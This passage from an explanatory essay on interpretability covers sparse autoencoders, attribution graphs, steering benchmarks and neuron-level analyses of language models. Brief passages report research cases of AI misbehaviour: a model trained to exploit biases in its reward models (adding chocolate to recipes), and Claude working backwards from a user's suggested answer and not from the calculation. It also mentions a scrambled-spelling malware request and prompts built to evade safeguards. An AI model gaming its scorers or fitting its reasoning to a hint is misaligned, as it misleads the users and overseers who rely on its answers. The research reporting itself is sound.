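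These shapes suggest an answer to the claim that different networks have nothing in common. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B both arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Gupta and colleagues found the same seven insensitive regions in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. Such arrangements could be kinds that networks share, even if no individual latent is. But all these models could learn the order of the days from the statistics of ordinary text, so the similarity doesn't show that they would also represent less regular knowledge in the same way.

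### Nested dictionaries

One response to these problems is to change how SAEs are trained. Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The first block of latents has to reconstruct the activations by itself, the first two blocks have to do so together, and so on. This should make absorption less likely. If the "starts with S" latent is in the first block and the "short" latent is not, the S latent has to be active on "short", because the first block must reconstruct the activations without the "short" latent.

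Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design, HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active latents. They compared it with other types on GPT-2:

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance captured | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
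| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.88 | 72% | 3% |

HierarchicalTopK was much more stable than plain TopK and only slightly less accurate. The L1 penalty was the most stable and the least accurate. It also favours "red circle" over "red" and "circle". Such compounds count as stable if every run learns them, so stability does not show that a feature is atomic.

Nesting does not seem to solve the problem of manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, and the average result was still a patchwork. The researcher also has to choose the block sizes, which affect how general the latents in each block are.

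### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that changing latents are compatible with a fixed set of underlying features, which they call atoms. For a small dictionary, their theorem guarantees recovery only for the most common atoms, so the latents can change as the dictionary grows while the atoms stay the same. Peng and colleagues derive three predictions from this argument that could have failed, and test them on two models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers.

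The theory implies that many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match (again, a cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Matching latents by when they were active instead gave 60% and 66%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

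Dictionaries trained on different texts should also overlap, because some atoms are common in both. In pairs of dictionaries trained on different collections, 26 to 59% of the directions matched. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions with the most variation, the median match was 1% and the highest was 15%. This makes it less likely that the dictionaries overlapped only because the collections were alike.

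According to the last prediction, a general latent that disappears when a dictionary grows should come back when it grows further, because a large enough dictionary has room for both the general feature and the specific ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with biological species, places and the first letters of words. On average, dictionaries with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents recovered every level of these hierarchies best. In one case, a latent for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered. But the dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest one. They suggest that splitting may be mainly a result of allowing too few active latents.

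This may explain why their results are almost the reverse of Leask and colleagues'. In GPT-2, the latents of a large dictionary looked like compounds of simpler ones from a small dictionary, but in the study by Peng and colleagues, the small dictionary had the compounds. One of its 4,096 latents responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, and it separated into clearer latents in the dictionary of 131,072. A dictionary with too few latents has to merge features that have little to do with each other, while one with spare latents can reduce the number of active latents by adding compounds. Leask and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty for every size of GPT-2 dictionary, whereas Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents as the dictionaries grew, which weakens the pressure to form compounds. A direct test would vary size and sparsity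 together on the same network.

The theory also fits some of the results on seeds. Its guarantee covers a shrinking share of the latents as a dictionary grows, and Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between larger dictionaries. In GPT-2, the unstable latents fired less than half as often, on average, as the stable ones. The theory fits curves less well, because it assumes that every activation is a sum of a few fixed directions. Enough directions can always approximate a curve like the one for character counts, but the calculation for the circle shows that their number and placement can then be arbitrary. A network might represent some things with atoms and others with manifolds.

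A 70% survival rate is good evidence that dictionaries do not divide up activations arbitrarily. For separate storage, it means that many latents are at least stable enough for an experimenter to test what happens when one is removed. It is weaker evidence of a shared kind, because each comparison was between dictionaries for the same model, and two models could each have a fixed but different set of atoms. Both models were also built to summarise texts, and whether the residual stream of a model that writes text has equally persistent atoms remains to be tested.

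## Evidence from interventions on the units

A latent could have an excellent label and reappear in every dictionary without ever affecting the network's output. To pass the test of selective causation, it must be able to affect the output on one occasion and have no effect on another where it is also relevant. To apply the test, an experimenter has to change the latent, leave the rest of the activation alone and observe the effect on the output.

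### Clamping, ablation and swapping

To clamp a latent is to hold it at a value the experimenter chooses. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the usual procedure, which they take from Templeton and colleagues:

1. Compute the latents for an activation $\mathbf{h}$, rebuild the activation from them, and keep a record of the part that the dictionary failed to rebuild.
2. Replace the value $z_i$ of one latent with the chosen value $\alpha$.
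3. Decode the altered list, add the unrebuilt part back, and let the network continue from the result.

Since the decoder only adds up directions, these steps amount to

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (\alpha - z_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's decoder direction. The clamp moves the activation along one direction, and the dictionary's errors elsewhere do no harm.

With $\alpha = 0$ the clamp is an ablation, which removes the latent's contribution. Many experimenters go further and set the latent to a negative multiple of its original value, which this section calls inhibition. In a swap, they inhibit one group of latents and give another group the values it had on a different input.

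These operations provide different kinds of evidence. Turning a latent up shows that later layers respond to its direction. In the best-known case, turning up the Golden Gate Bridge latent made Claude 3 Sonnet's replies focus on the bridge, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. This is good evidence that the direction is related to the bridge. But because the experimenters supplied the activity themselves, it does not show that the latent was responsible when the model mentioned the bridge without intervention.

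Ablation is the better test of that, although it misses a latent if something else would take over its function. A swap is the most demanding of the three because it has to produce a particular new answer. Almost any damage might stop a model from answering "Austin", but it would rarely make the model answer "Sacramento" instead.

### A copy of the network made of latents

An ablation measures a latent's total effect on the output without showing the route. To trace routes, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built an approximate copy of a network out of latents, which they call a replacement model. Its parts come from a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at its own layer and helps to imitate the feed-forward block at that layer and, unlike a latent in an ordinary transcoder, at every later one:

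$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\,\ell} = D^{1\to\ell}\mathbf{z}^1 + D^{2\to\ell}\mathbf{z}^2 + \dots + D^{\ell\to\ell}\mathbf{z}^\ell$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^k$ lists the latents of layer $k$, and the columns of $D^{k\to\ell}$ are the patterns they write at layer $\ell$. The largest versions had 10 million latents for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Run on its own, such a copy drifts from the original because each layer passes its errors to the next. In a test that left out tokens the original got wrong or was more than 80% sure of, the best copy of the small model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy for each prompt they study by adding, at each layer and token, the difference between the block's true output and the imitation. They also fix the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale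 activations between layers, at their values from the original's run on that prompt. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the original's output, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

Each added difference is an error term, the part of a block's computation that the latents did not capture. In a diagram, an error term has arrows going out but none coming in, and nobody can label it. For the largest Haiku dictionary, the normalised reconstruction error was about 22%, with an average of 235 active latents per token. On some prompts, error terms dominate the diagram. When a user asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

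With attention held fixed, each contribution to a latent $t$ is a simple product, as with ordinary transcoders, and the contributions add up:

$$\text{input to } t = \sum_s z_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The sum runs over earlier latents, error terms and the tokens of the prompt (for error terms and tokens, the recorded vector replaces $z_s$). An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the prompt through the latents to the output. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts with little influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

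Researchers then sort the surviving latents into groups by hand, because single latents are often too specific. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. The units in their simplified diagrams, and in most of their interventions, are therefore groups that researchers assembled for one prompt. Such a group can still be a discrete item, just as a sentence in a word processor can be one even if its parts are stored in different places. Grouping by hand gives researchers some freedom to choose groups that make a tidy story, although Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report fixing their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention.

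### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state and then its capital. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the attribution graph. On the longer route, latents for Dallas activated a group for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes naming a capital. Together, the two groups activated latents that promote the answer "Austin". The shorter route consisted of arrows directly from the Dallas latents to the Austin latents.

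They then inhibited each group in Haiku itself. Inhibiting the Dallas latents weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting the latents for "capital" weakened the group for naming a capital and left the Texas group largely unchanged. When they inhibited the group for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

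For the swap, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which latents represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps with places that are not US states also worked but required a stronger intervention, perhaps because those latents fit less naturally into this computation.

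The experiment is strong evidence that something standing for Texas lies between the question and the answer. The prompt never mentions Texas, so the group cannot just be repeating a word from it. The later steps also used California as the same kind of input when it replaced Texas, which would be hard to explain if the Texas group were just activity that happened to help produce "Austin". However, the experiment isolates only a network state that stands for Texas, not one that stands for Dallas being in Texas, because the link between the two is in the weights.

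The intervention method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so some effects on other latents have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers, which the method does not guarantee.

More systematic tests gave mixed results. Across pairs of latents, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the earlier latent's influence on the later one in the graph and the effect of ablating the earlier latent in the original network. When they made the same small changes to the corrected copy and the original network, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

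A cross-layer transcoder can also hide steps. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the country that goes with Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a chain in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforced one another. The cross-layer version collapsed the repeated Copenhagen latents into the first layer. This makes its graph easier to read, but the graph misrepresents the original network if the repeated exchange occurs there.

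### Several routes at once

Lindsey and colleagues found several routes at work on almost every prompt they examined, as with the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one route starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another starts from Jordan's name and promotes basketball. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the group of features at the start of each route in turn. Each time, this greatly weakened the answer but changed the other group much less, as one would expect if the routes were separate.

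Haiku's arithmetic has a similar division. For 36 + 59, one set of latents computes the approximate sum and another computes its last digit. When the researchers inhibited the latents for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, which is still about the right size. Inhibiting the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91. Adding the remaining 9 to itself would explain the last digit of 98, but adding the remaining 6 to itself would give 92 in the second case, not 91.

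In another case the routes led to different answers. Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Latents for preeclampsia were active, although the word did not appear, and so were latents for gallbladder and bile duct disorders. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia latents, the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. So a model can represent an alternative diagnosis without basing its answer on it, and inhibiting the latents for the first diagnosis can change the answer to one that fits the alternative.

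The published cases are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The published cases show that a language model can have separable causal routes, but not how much of its behaviour works that way.

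### Which ground did Clouseau use?

Suppose that a network represents both of Clouseau's grounds, the one about the hotel and the one about the train, and that its unit for "the butler is lying" becomes active when its total input exceeds 1. The following invented cases show why ablation alone may not reveal which ground the network used:

| What happens | Input from hotel | Input from train | Ablate hotel | Ablate train |
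|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hotel acts | 1.2 | 0 | Conclusion lost | Conclusion kept |
| Each is enough | 1.2 | 1.2 | Conclusion kept | Conclusion kept |
| Both are needed | 0.6 | 0.6 | Conclusion lost | Conclusion lost |
| The train is in reserve | 1.2 | 0, but 1.2 if the hotel is ablated | Conclusion kept | Conclusion kept |

The second and fourth rows give identical results under ablation, although people would ordinarily describe them differently. In the second, Clouseau used both grounds. In the fourth, he used only the hotel but would have used the train if he had needed to. One can tell the rows apart by looking at what each ground contributed on the actual occasion, which an attribution graph is meant to record. One can also ablate the hotel while holding the train's contribution at its original value. Clouseau then still reaches the conclusion in the second row, but not in the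 fourth.

Inhibition can be misleading here. If an experimenter reverses the hotel's contribution in the second row instead of removing it, the total input is −1.2 + 1.2 = 0, and the conclusion disappears. The train would seem not to have been enough, but only because the reversed contribution cancelled it. Many of the published experiments use this kind of inhibition, so they are better evidence that a group contributed to the answer than that the answer depended on it.

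The question about Clouseau would have an answer only if a graph contained a separate unit or group of units for each ground. The graph would have to show that one ground contributed substantially to the conclusion and the other contributed little or nothing, with error terms too small to hide a missing contribution. Interventions in the original network would have to confirm this. The idle ground should also act on some other occasion, since otherwise it might be incapable of acting. A finding that both grounds contributed would also answer the question.

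A missing arrow would still not prove that a ground had no effect. The graphs hold attention fixed, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but left out how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that computation acted by directing attention. A graph could miss a belief about the train in the same way. The graphs also omit inactive latents by default, although the absence of a latent can matter. For instance, Haiku has latents for being unable to answer. They are active by default in conversation, and the name of a famous person suppresses them.

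No published case has exactly Clouseau's structure. One of the closest involves a model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, including one toward chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model output "Chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues found one route to this answer through latents for the scoring biases and a stronger one directly from ordinary recipe latents, but inhibiting the bias latents still changed the answer to "vegetables". Both routes contributed, and the graph roughly indicates their relative strengths. Because the intervention was an inhibition, it does not show whether the recipe route alone would have been enough.

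Two arithmetic problems come closer to showing a case where one ground for an answer affects the model and another has no effect. In both, the user suggested a final answer before Haiku worked through the steps. The first problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot directly compute. It wrote 0.8, and the graph suggests that it worked backwards from the user's suggested answer of 4. The next step was to multiply by 5, and 4 ÷ 5 is 0.8. Inhibiting the latents for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. The second problem required the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can compute, and the graph showed it working from the square root of 64. When Lindsey and colleagues varied the suggested answers, Haiku's working on the cosine followed the suggestion every time, while its working on the square root always reached the correct result.

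A suggested answer was therefore available on both occasions but seems to have determined the result on only one. The test of selective causation requires this pattern, and the question "did it rely on the hint or on the calculation?" had an answer. But the two suggestions belonged to different problems, so they were not a single state that had an effect on one occasion and not on the other. Changing the hint would also have revealed the difference without any dictionary. The latents added an account of where the hint entered the working.

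Ramsey and colleagues thought that questions of this kind made no sense for Network A. For Haiku, they do make sense for some representations, such as those of Texas and preeclampsia. But these represent a state and a disease, whereas Clouseau's grounds are propositions, such as that the hotel is closed. A graph could show whether that proposition had an effect only if the proposition had its own unit or a definite arrangement of units.

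### Whether latents are good handles

If latents are the units that a network uses, turning one up should be a good way to steer the network, meaning to make it produce the matching concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two Gemma 2 models, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the published labels of SAE latents. The model had to follow an everyday instruction and include the concept in its answer. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero. *AxBench* also tested how well each method detected the concept in labelled texts, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

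| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Small trained changes to the weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| One direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |

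Difference in means is a simple method that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the resulting direction. With only 144 labelled examples per concept, it beat latents from dictionaries that take far more compute to train.

The comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage when a latent's label is wrong, because the latent is tested on producing a concept it never represented, while the rival methods learn the intended concept from examples. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels are at least partly responsible for the result. But labels cannot be the whole explanation, because choosing the latent that best detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving steering. Evidently the latent that best detects a concept is often not the one that produces it.

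Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 with a different way of choosing latents. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and used the tags people had given them as labels. They measured the share of each post's tokens on which a latent was active and checked how well this share predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags, as well as latents with little apparent influence on the output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs per forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. It remained below prompting, but the gap mostly closed on the score for including the concept, which depends most directly on the label.

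Their title claims that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", which is true of difference in means but not of prompting. The comparison is also between the best 50 pairs per forum and an average over hundreds of concepts that nobody had selected for ease of steering. Prompting also scored higher on the new, simpler labels. The reply therefore shows that some latents steer well, but not that a typical one does. More interestingly, dropping the filter for influence on the output made only a modest difference. Latents chosen solely because they were active on the right posts still tended to have the right effect. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen, since a correlation need not be causal, and it is in some tension with the failure of the best detectors in AxBench.

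In preliminary notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, published in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give an example of how such failures arise. The model they studied answered "Green" when asked for the colour of grass in one word. Two of the latents active on this prompt looked almost the same, since both were most active on text about the colour green and directly promoted words for green. Inhibiting the first changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the second had no effect. The second latent connected mainly to later latents for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

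That second latent comes closer to passing the test of selective causation than anything in the graphs above. It was active on both prompts and relevant to both, yet it affected the answer to only one. (The notes do not report whether the first latent was idle on the hex question, which would have completed the pattern.)

To find out how common the problem is, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, only one of which steered the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group by how likely they were to steer the answer. A perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one averages 0.5. Given only the texts on which each latent was most active, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words that each latent directly promotes lowered the score to 0.446, and adding the later latents it connects to lowered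 it to 0.355. There were only ten groups, and because the researchers chose latents that looked alike, these figures overstate how uninformative an ordinary label is. But they fit the result from AxBench that choosing latents by when they are active can pick the wrong one.

### A poor tool or an absent unit

A latent can fail to steer even when the network has a unit for the concept. The label may be wrong, the latent may have absorbed part of another concept, or the effect may need several latents. The steering may also be so strong that it spoils the answer. In AxBench, stronger steering made the model worse at following the instruction under every method, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model.

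The benchmark helps to separate the two explanations. ReFT-r1 uses a single direction per concept at the same layers as the SAEs, and it steered more than three times as well. So for many of these concepts, the layer has a direction that brings the concept into the answer, but the SAE latent was not that direction. This is evidence against the dictionary as a tool, and some evidence that directions can be used to control the network. It is weaker evidence about units, because ReFT-r1's directions are trained to have this effect, and later layers may respond to a direction that the network seldom or never uses on its own.

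Showing that a unit is absent would require a model that handles a concept well even though every method of finding a direction or group for that concept fails, including methods trained on labelled examples. Unexplained prompts do not show this, because a graph full of error terms may mean either that the dictionary missed some units or that part of the computation does not divide into units at all.

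Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error by turning some of it into latents, but that may not settle which of these possibilities is right. Ameisen and colleagues found signs that copies of the network built with larger dictionaries predicted the effects of interventions slightly worse. If that trend is real, adding latents can improve the description of a network's activity without improving the description of what causes that activity.

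## Evidence from individual neurons

Researchers turned to sparse dictionaries because they believed that a network's neurons could not be interpreted individually. In 2026 several groups re-examined the neurons and concluded that this belief is mostly wrong, at least for current language models. If they are right, discrete units do not need restoring, because the networks already have them. The 1990 argument applied only to networks whose hidden neurons cannot comfortably be interpreted as symbols, so it would not apply to these models. Researchers would also no longer need to ask whether a unit belongs to the network or only to the dictionary, since a neuron is part of the network.

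### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

The claims concern the hidden neurons of the feed-forward blocks, not the numbers in the residual stream. In most recent language models, such a neuron takes two dot products with the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$, passes one of them through a function called SiLU, and multiplies the results:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}) \times (\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

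SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so it works as a gate. When the gate is open, the other dot product determines whether the activation $a$ is positive or negative. The neuron then adds $a\mathbf{w}$ to the residual stream, where the pattern $\mathbf{w}$ is the same for every input. A negative activation therefore subtracts $\mathbf{w}$. Adding and subtracting the pattern can mean quite different things, so researchers describe the two signs separately and call them the neuron's poles.

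Which inputs make a neuron fire depends on $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{u}$, while what it adds depends on $\mathbf{w}$. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the name John both times, although its inputs look as mixed as those of the neuron for academic citations and Korean text. An automatic label that describes when the neuron is active does not mention John.

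### A circuit of about 200 neurons

If neurons are good units, a fairly small number of them should account for a simple behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this with subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers like", it should prefer "does" to "do". They used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns to estimate how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes to the preference for the right verb, and selected the highest-scoring ones. On 40 further pairs, they checked whether the preference remained when they set all the other neurons to their average values, and whether it disappeared when they did this only to the selected neurons.

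About 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 per token, came close to a perfect result on both checks, counting a neuron once for each token at which it acts. Circuits made of latents from a published set of SAEs were no smaller at the same accuracy, even though they could also include the dictionary's error term.

Earlier work on circuits had favoured dictionaries, partly because researchers had usually compared them with the numbers in a block's output instead of the neurons' activations $a$. Each output number is a sum of contributions from all the block's neurons, and the network doesn't apply any function to it individually, so there is little reason for it to have a meaning of its own. Using $a$ made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap with dictionaries.

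The circuit is also small because the task is narrow. The test sentences have a lot in common, and setting a neuron to its average preserves what they share, so the 200 neurons only have to carry the difference between singular and plural.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the experiment on Dallas, Texas and Austin in the chat version of the model. They found 257 neurons with a large estimated contribution and picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels. These fell into six groups that match the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing the activity of one neuron from the group for naming a capital switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

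So two models from different companies, studied with different types of unit, seem to go through the same steps, which is some evidence for a shared kind. But Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for, and they chose 23 neurons for their labels, leaving 234 unexplained. The labels are also fairly loose. One neuron in the Dallas group responds primarily to Houston, and one in the group for saying "Austin" has a label about words ending in "un". The group represents Dallas more precisely than its members do, so the discrete unit may again be a set that researchers assembled by hand.

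### Cammarata's 90%

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attracted wide attention for a much broader claim. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles do one main job, often with a few minor extensions. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

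InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network, supplied the standard examples of polysemantic neurons. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both share. Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in the network's late layers mainly to its architecture, and finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret after ordinary improvements, with no change in size or training data.

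Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks with too few neurons pack unrelated features together, as in the toy models of superposition, the small versions should have had more neurons that respond to unrelated features. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. This pattern is hard to explain as an accident of labelling. However, an image classifier has far fewer rare and unrelated things to store than a language model does.

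Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures are cases of recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gains new functions during training that develop from its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the mixture was arbitrary.

The 90% depends heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one job if weak activity doesn't count or if these are all one topic, and several otherwise. Some apparent extra jobs are mistakes by the labelling tool. The Titanic neuron often fires just before the word "boat", and a tool that looks only at the preceding text will miss this. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a labelling method that assumes instead that neurons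 are polysemantic. It uses language-model agents to break each description into its smallest parts, then sorts the parts into distinct meanings. It would presumably find at least two meanings in the "iy" neuron.

This neuron's history explains why "iy" and "do it yourself" share it, but knowing a neuron's history isn't enough to tell how many meanings it has. A symbol has to stand for something, and it isn't obvious what single thing this neuron stands for.

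Other researchers were less enthusiastic than many people online. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch, according to MIT Technology Review reporting cited in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' workings are understood by anyone, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

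Potts's complaint is fair when applied to the 90% figure, because the audits are preliminary and the number depends on the thresholds. The essay calls itself a working hypothesis. Hilton's complaint is compatible with the estimate, because one could know what nearly every neuron stands for without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer together. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

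### Sorting a neuron's activity by its effects

One way to make the counting less arbitrary is to examine how the rest of the network uses a neuron. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced which earlier neurons drove an activation and which later neurons used it. They grouped these small circuits into "modes". Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron serves the same function in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

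Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its feed-forward blocks contain many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers silenced the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss (how badly it predicts text) rose by only 2.9%. This gives some support to Cammarata's habit of discounting weak activity. But the 2.9% is an average, and a model could lose many rarely needed facts without changing it much.

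They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in three ways:

- A model that had only the description could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because a label that is much too broad would also pass it. "American geography" would be enough to separate a passage about Colorado from most random text.
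- A model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these predictions undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
- Agents used descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last two tests are harder to pass with a vague or mistaken description, but they show only that the descriptions work on the kinds of text the researchers tried. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for the same tests on gibberish, on patterns a model has to learn within a single prompt, and on prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

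### Larger models use more neurons at once

The sparsity result came from a single model. Each of its feed-forward blocks has a shared expert that is always on, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues neither counted nor silenced the shared expert's neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) included them, and the share of active neurons that the model kept under the same rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced that share to 12%.

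The same post reports a test of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons per token the model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the larger models still needed more neurons per token.

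| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These figures are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job, since a larger model may use more knowledge to process each word. But they are evidence against the hope that neurons will provide short explanations. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used an average of 235 latents per token, about a thousandth of the figure for the largest Gemma model. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the transcoder's reconstructions had a substantial error. Still, it suggests that dictionaries may be useful for giving shorter explanations even if every neuron is readable.

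Expert neurons may be less selective than they appear. In two mixture-of-experts models, their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router had sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai does not report this check for the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

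### Two unrelated concepts at once

A neuron that fires on many kinds of input would still be a usable unit if it always made the same contribution. Researchers have often assumed that neurons don't. For example, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) assumes that each neuron's activation contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context.

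Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, tested this by looking at what neurons write. Their tool, the J-lens, translates a pattern in the residual stream into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains how it works: nudge the residual stream at a given layer, record how the final layer moves, and average over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix $J_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. With $V$ for the matrix that turns the final layer into a score for each token,

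$$V J_\ell \mathbf{w}$$

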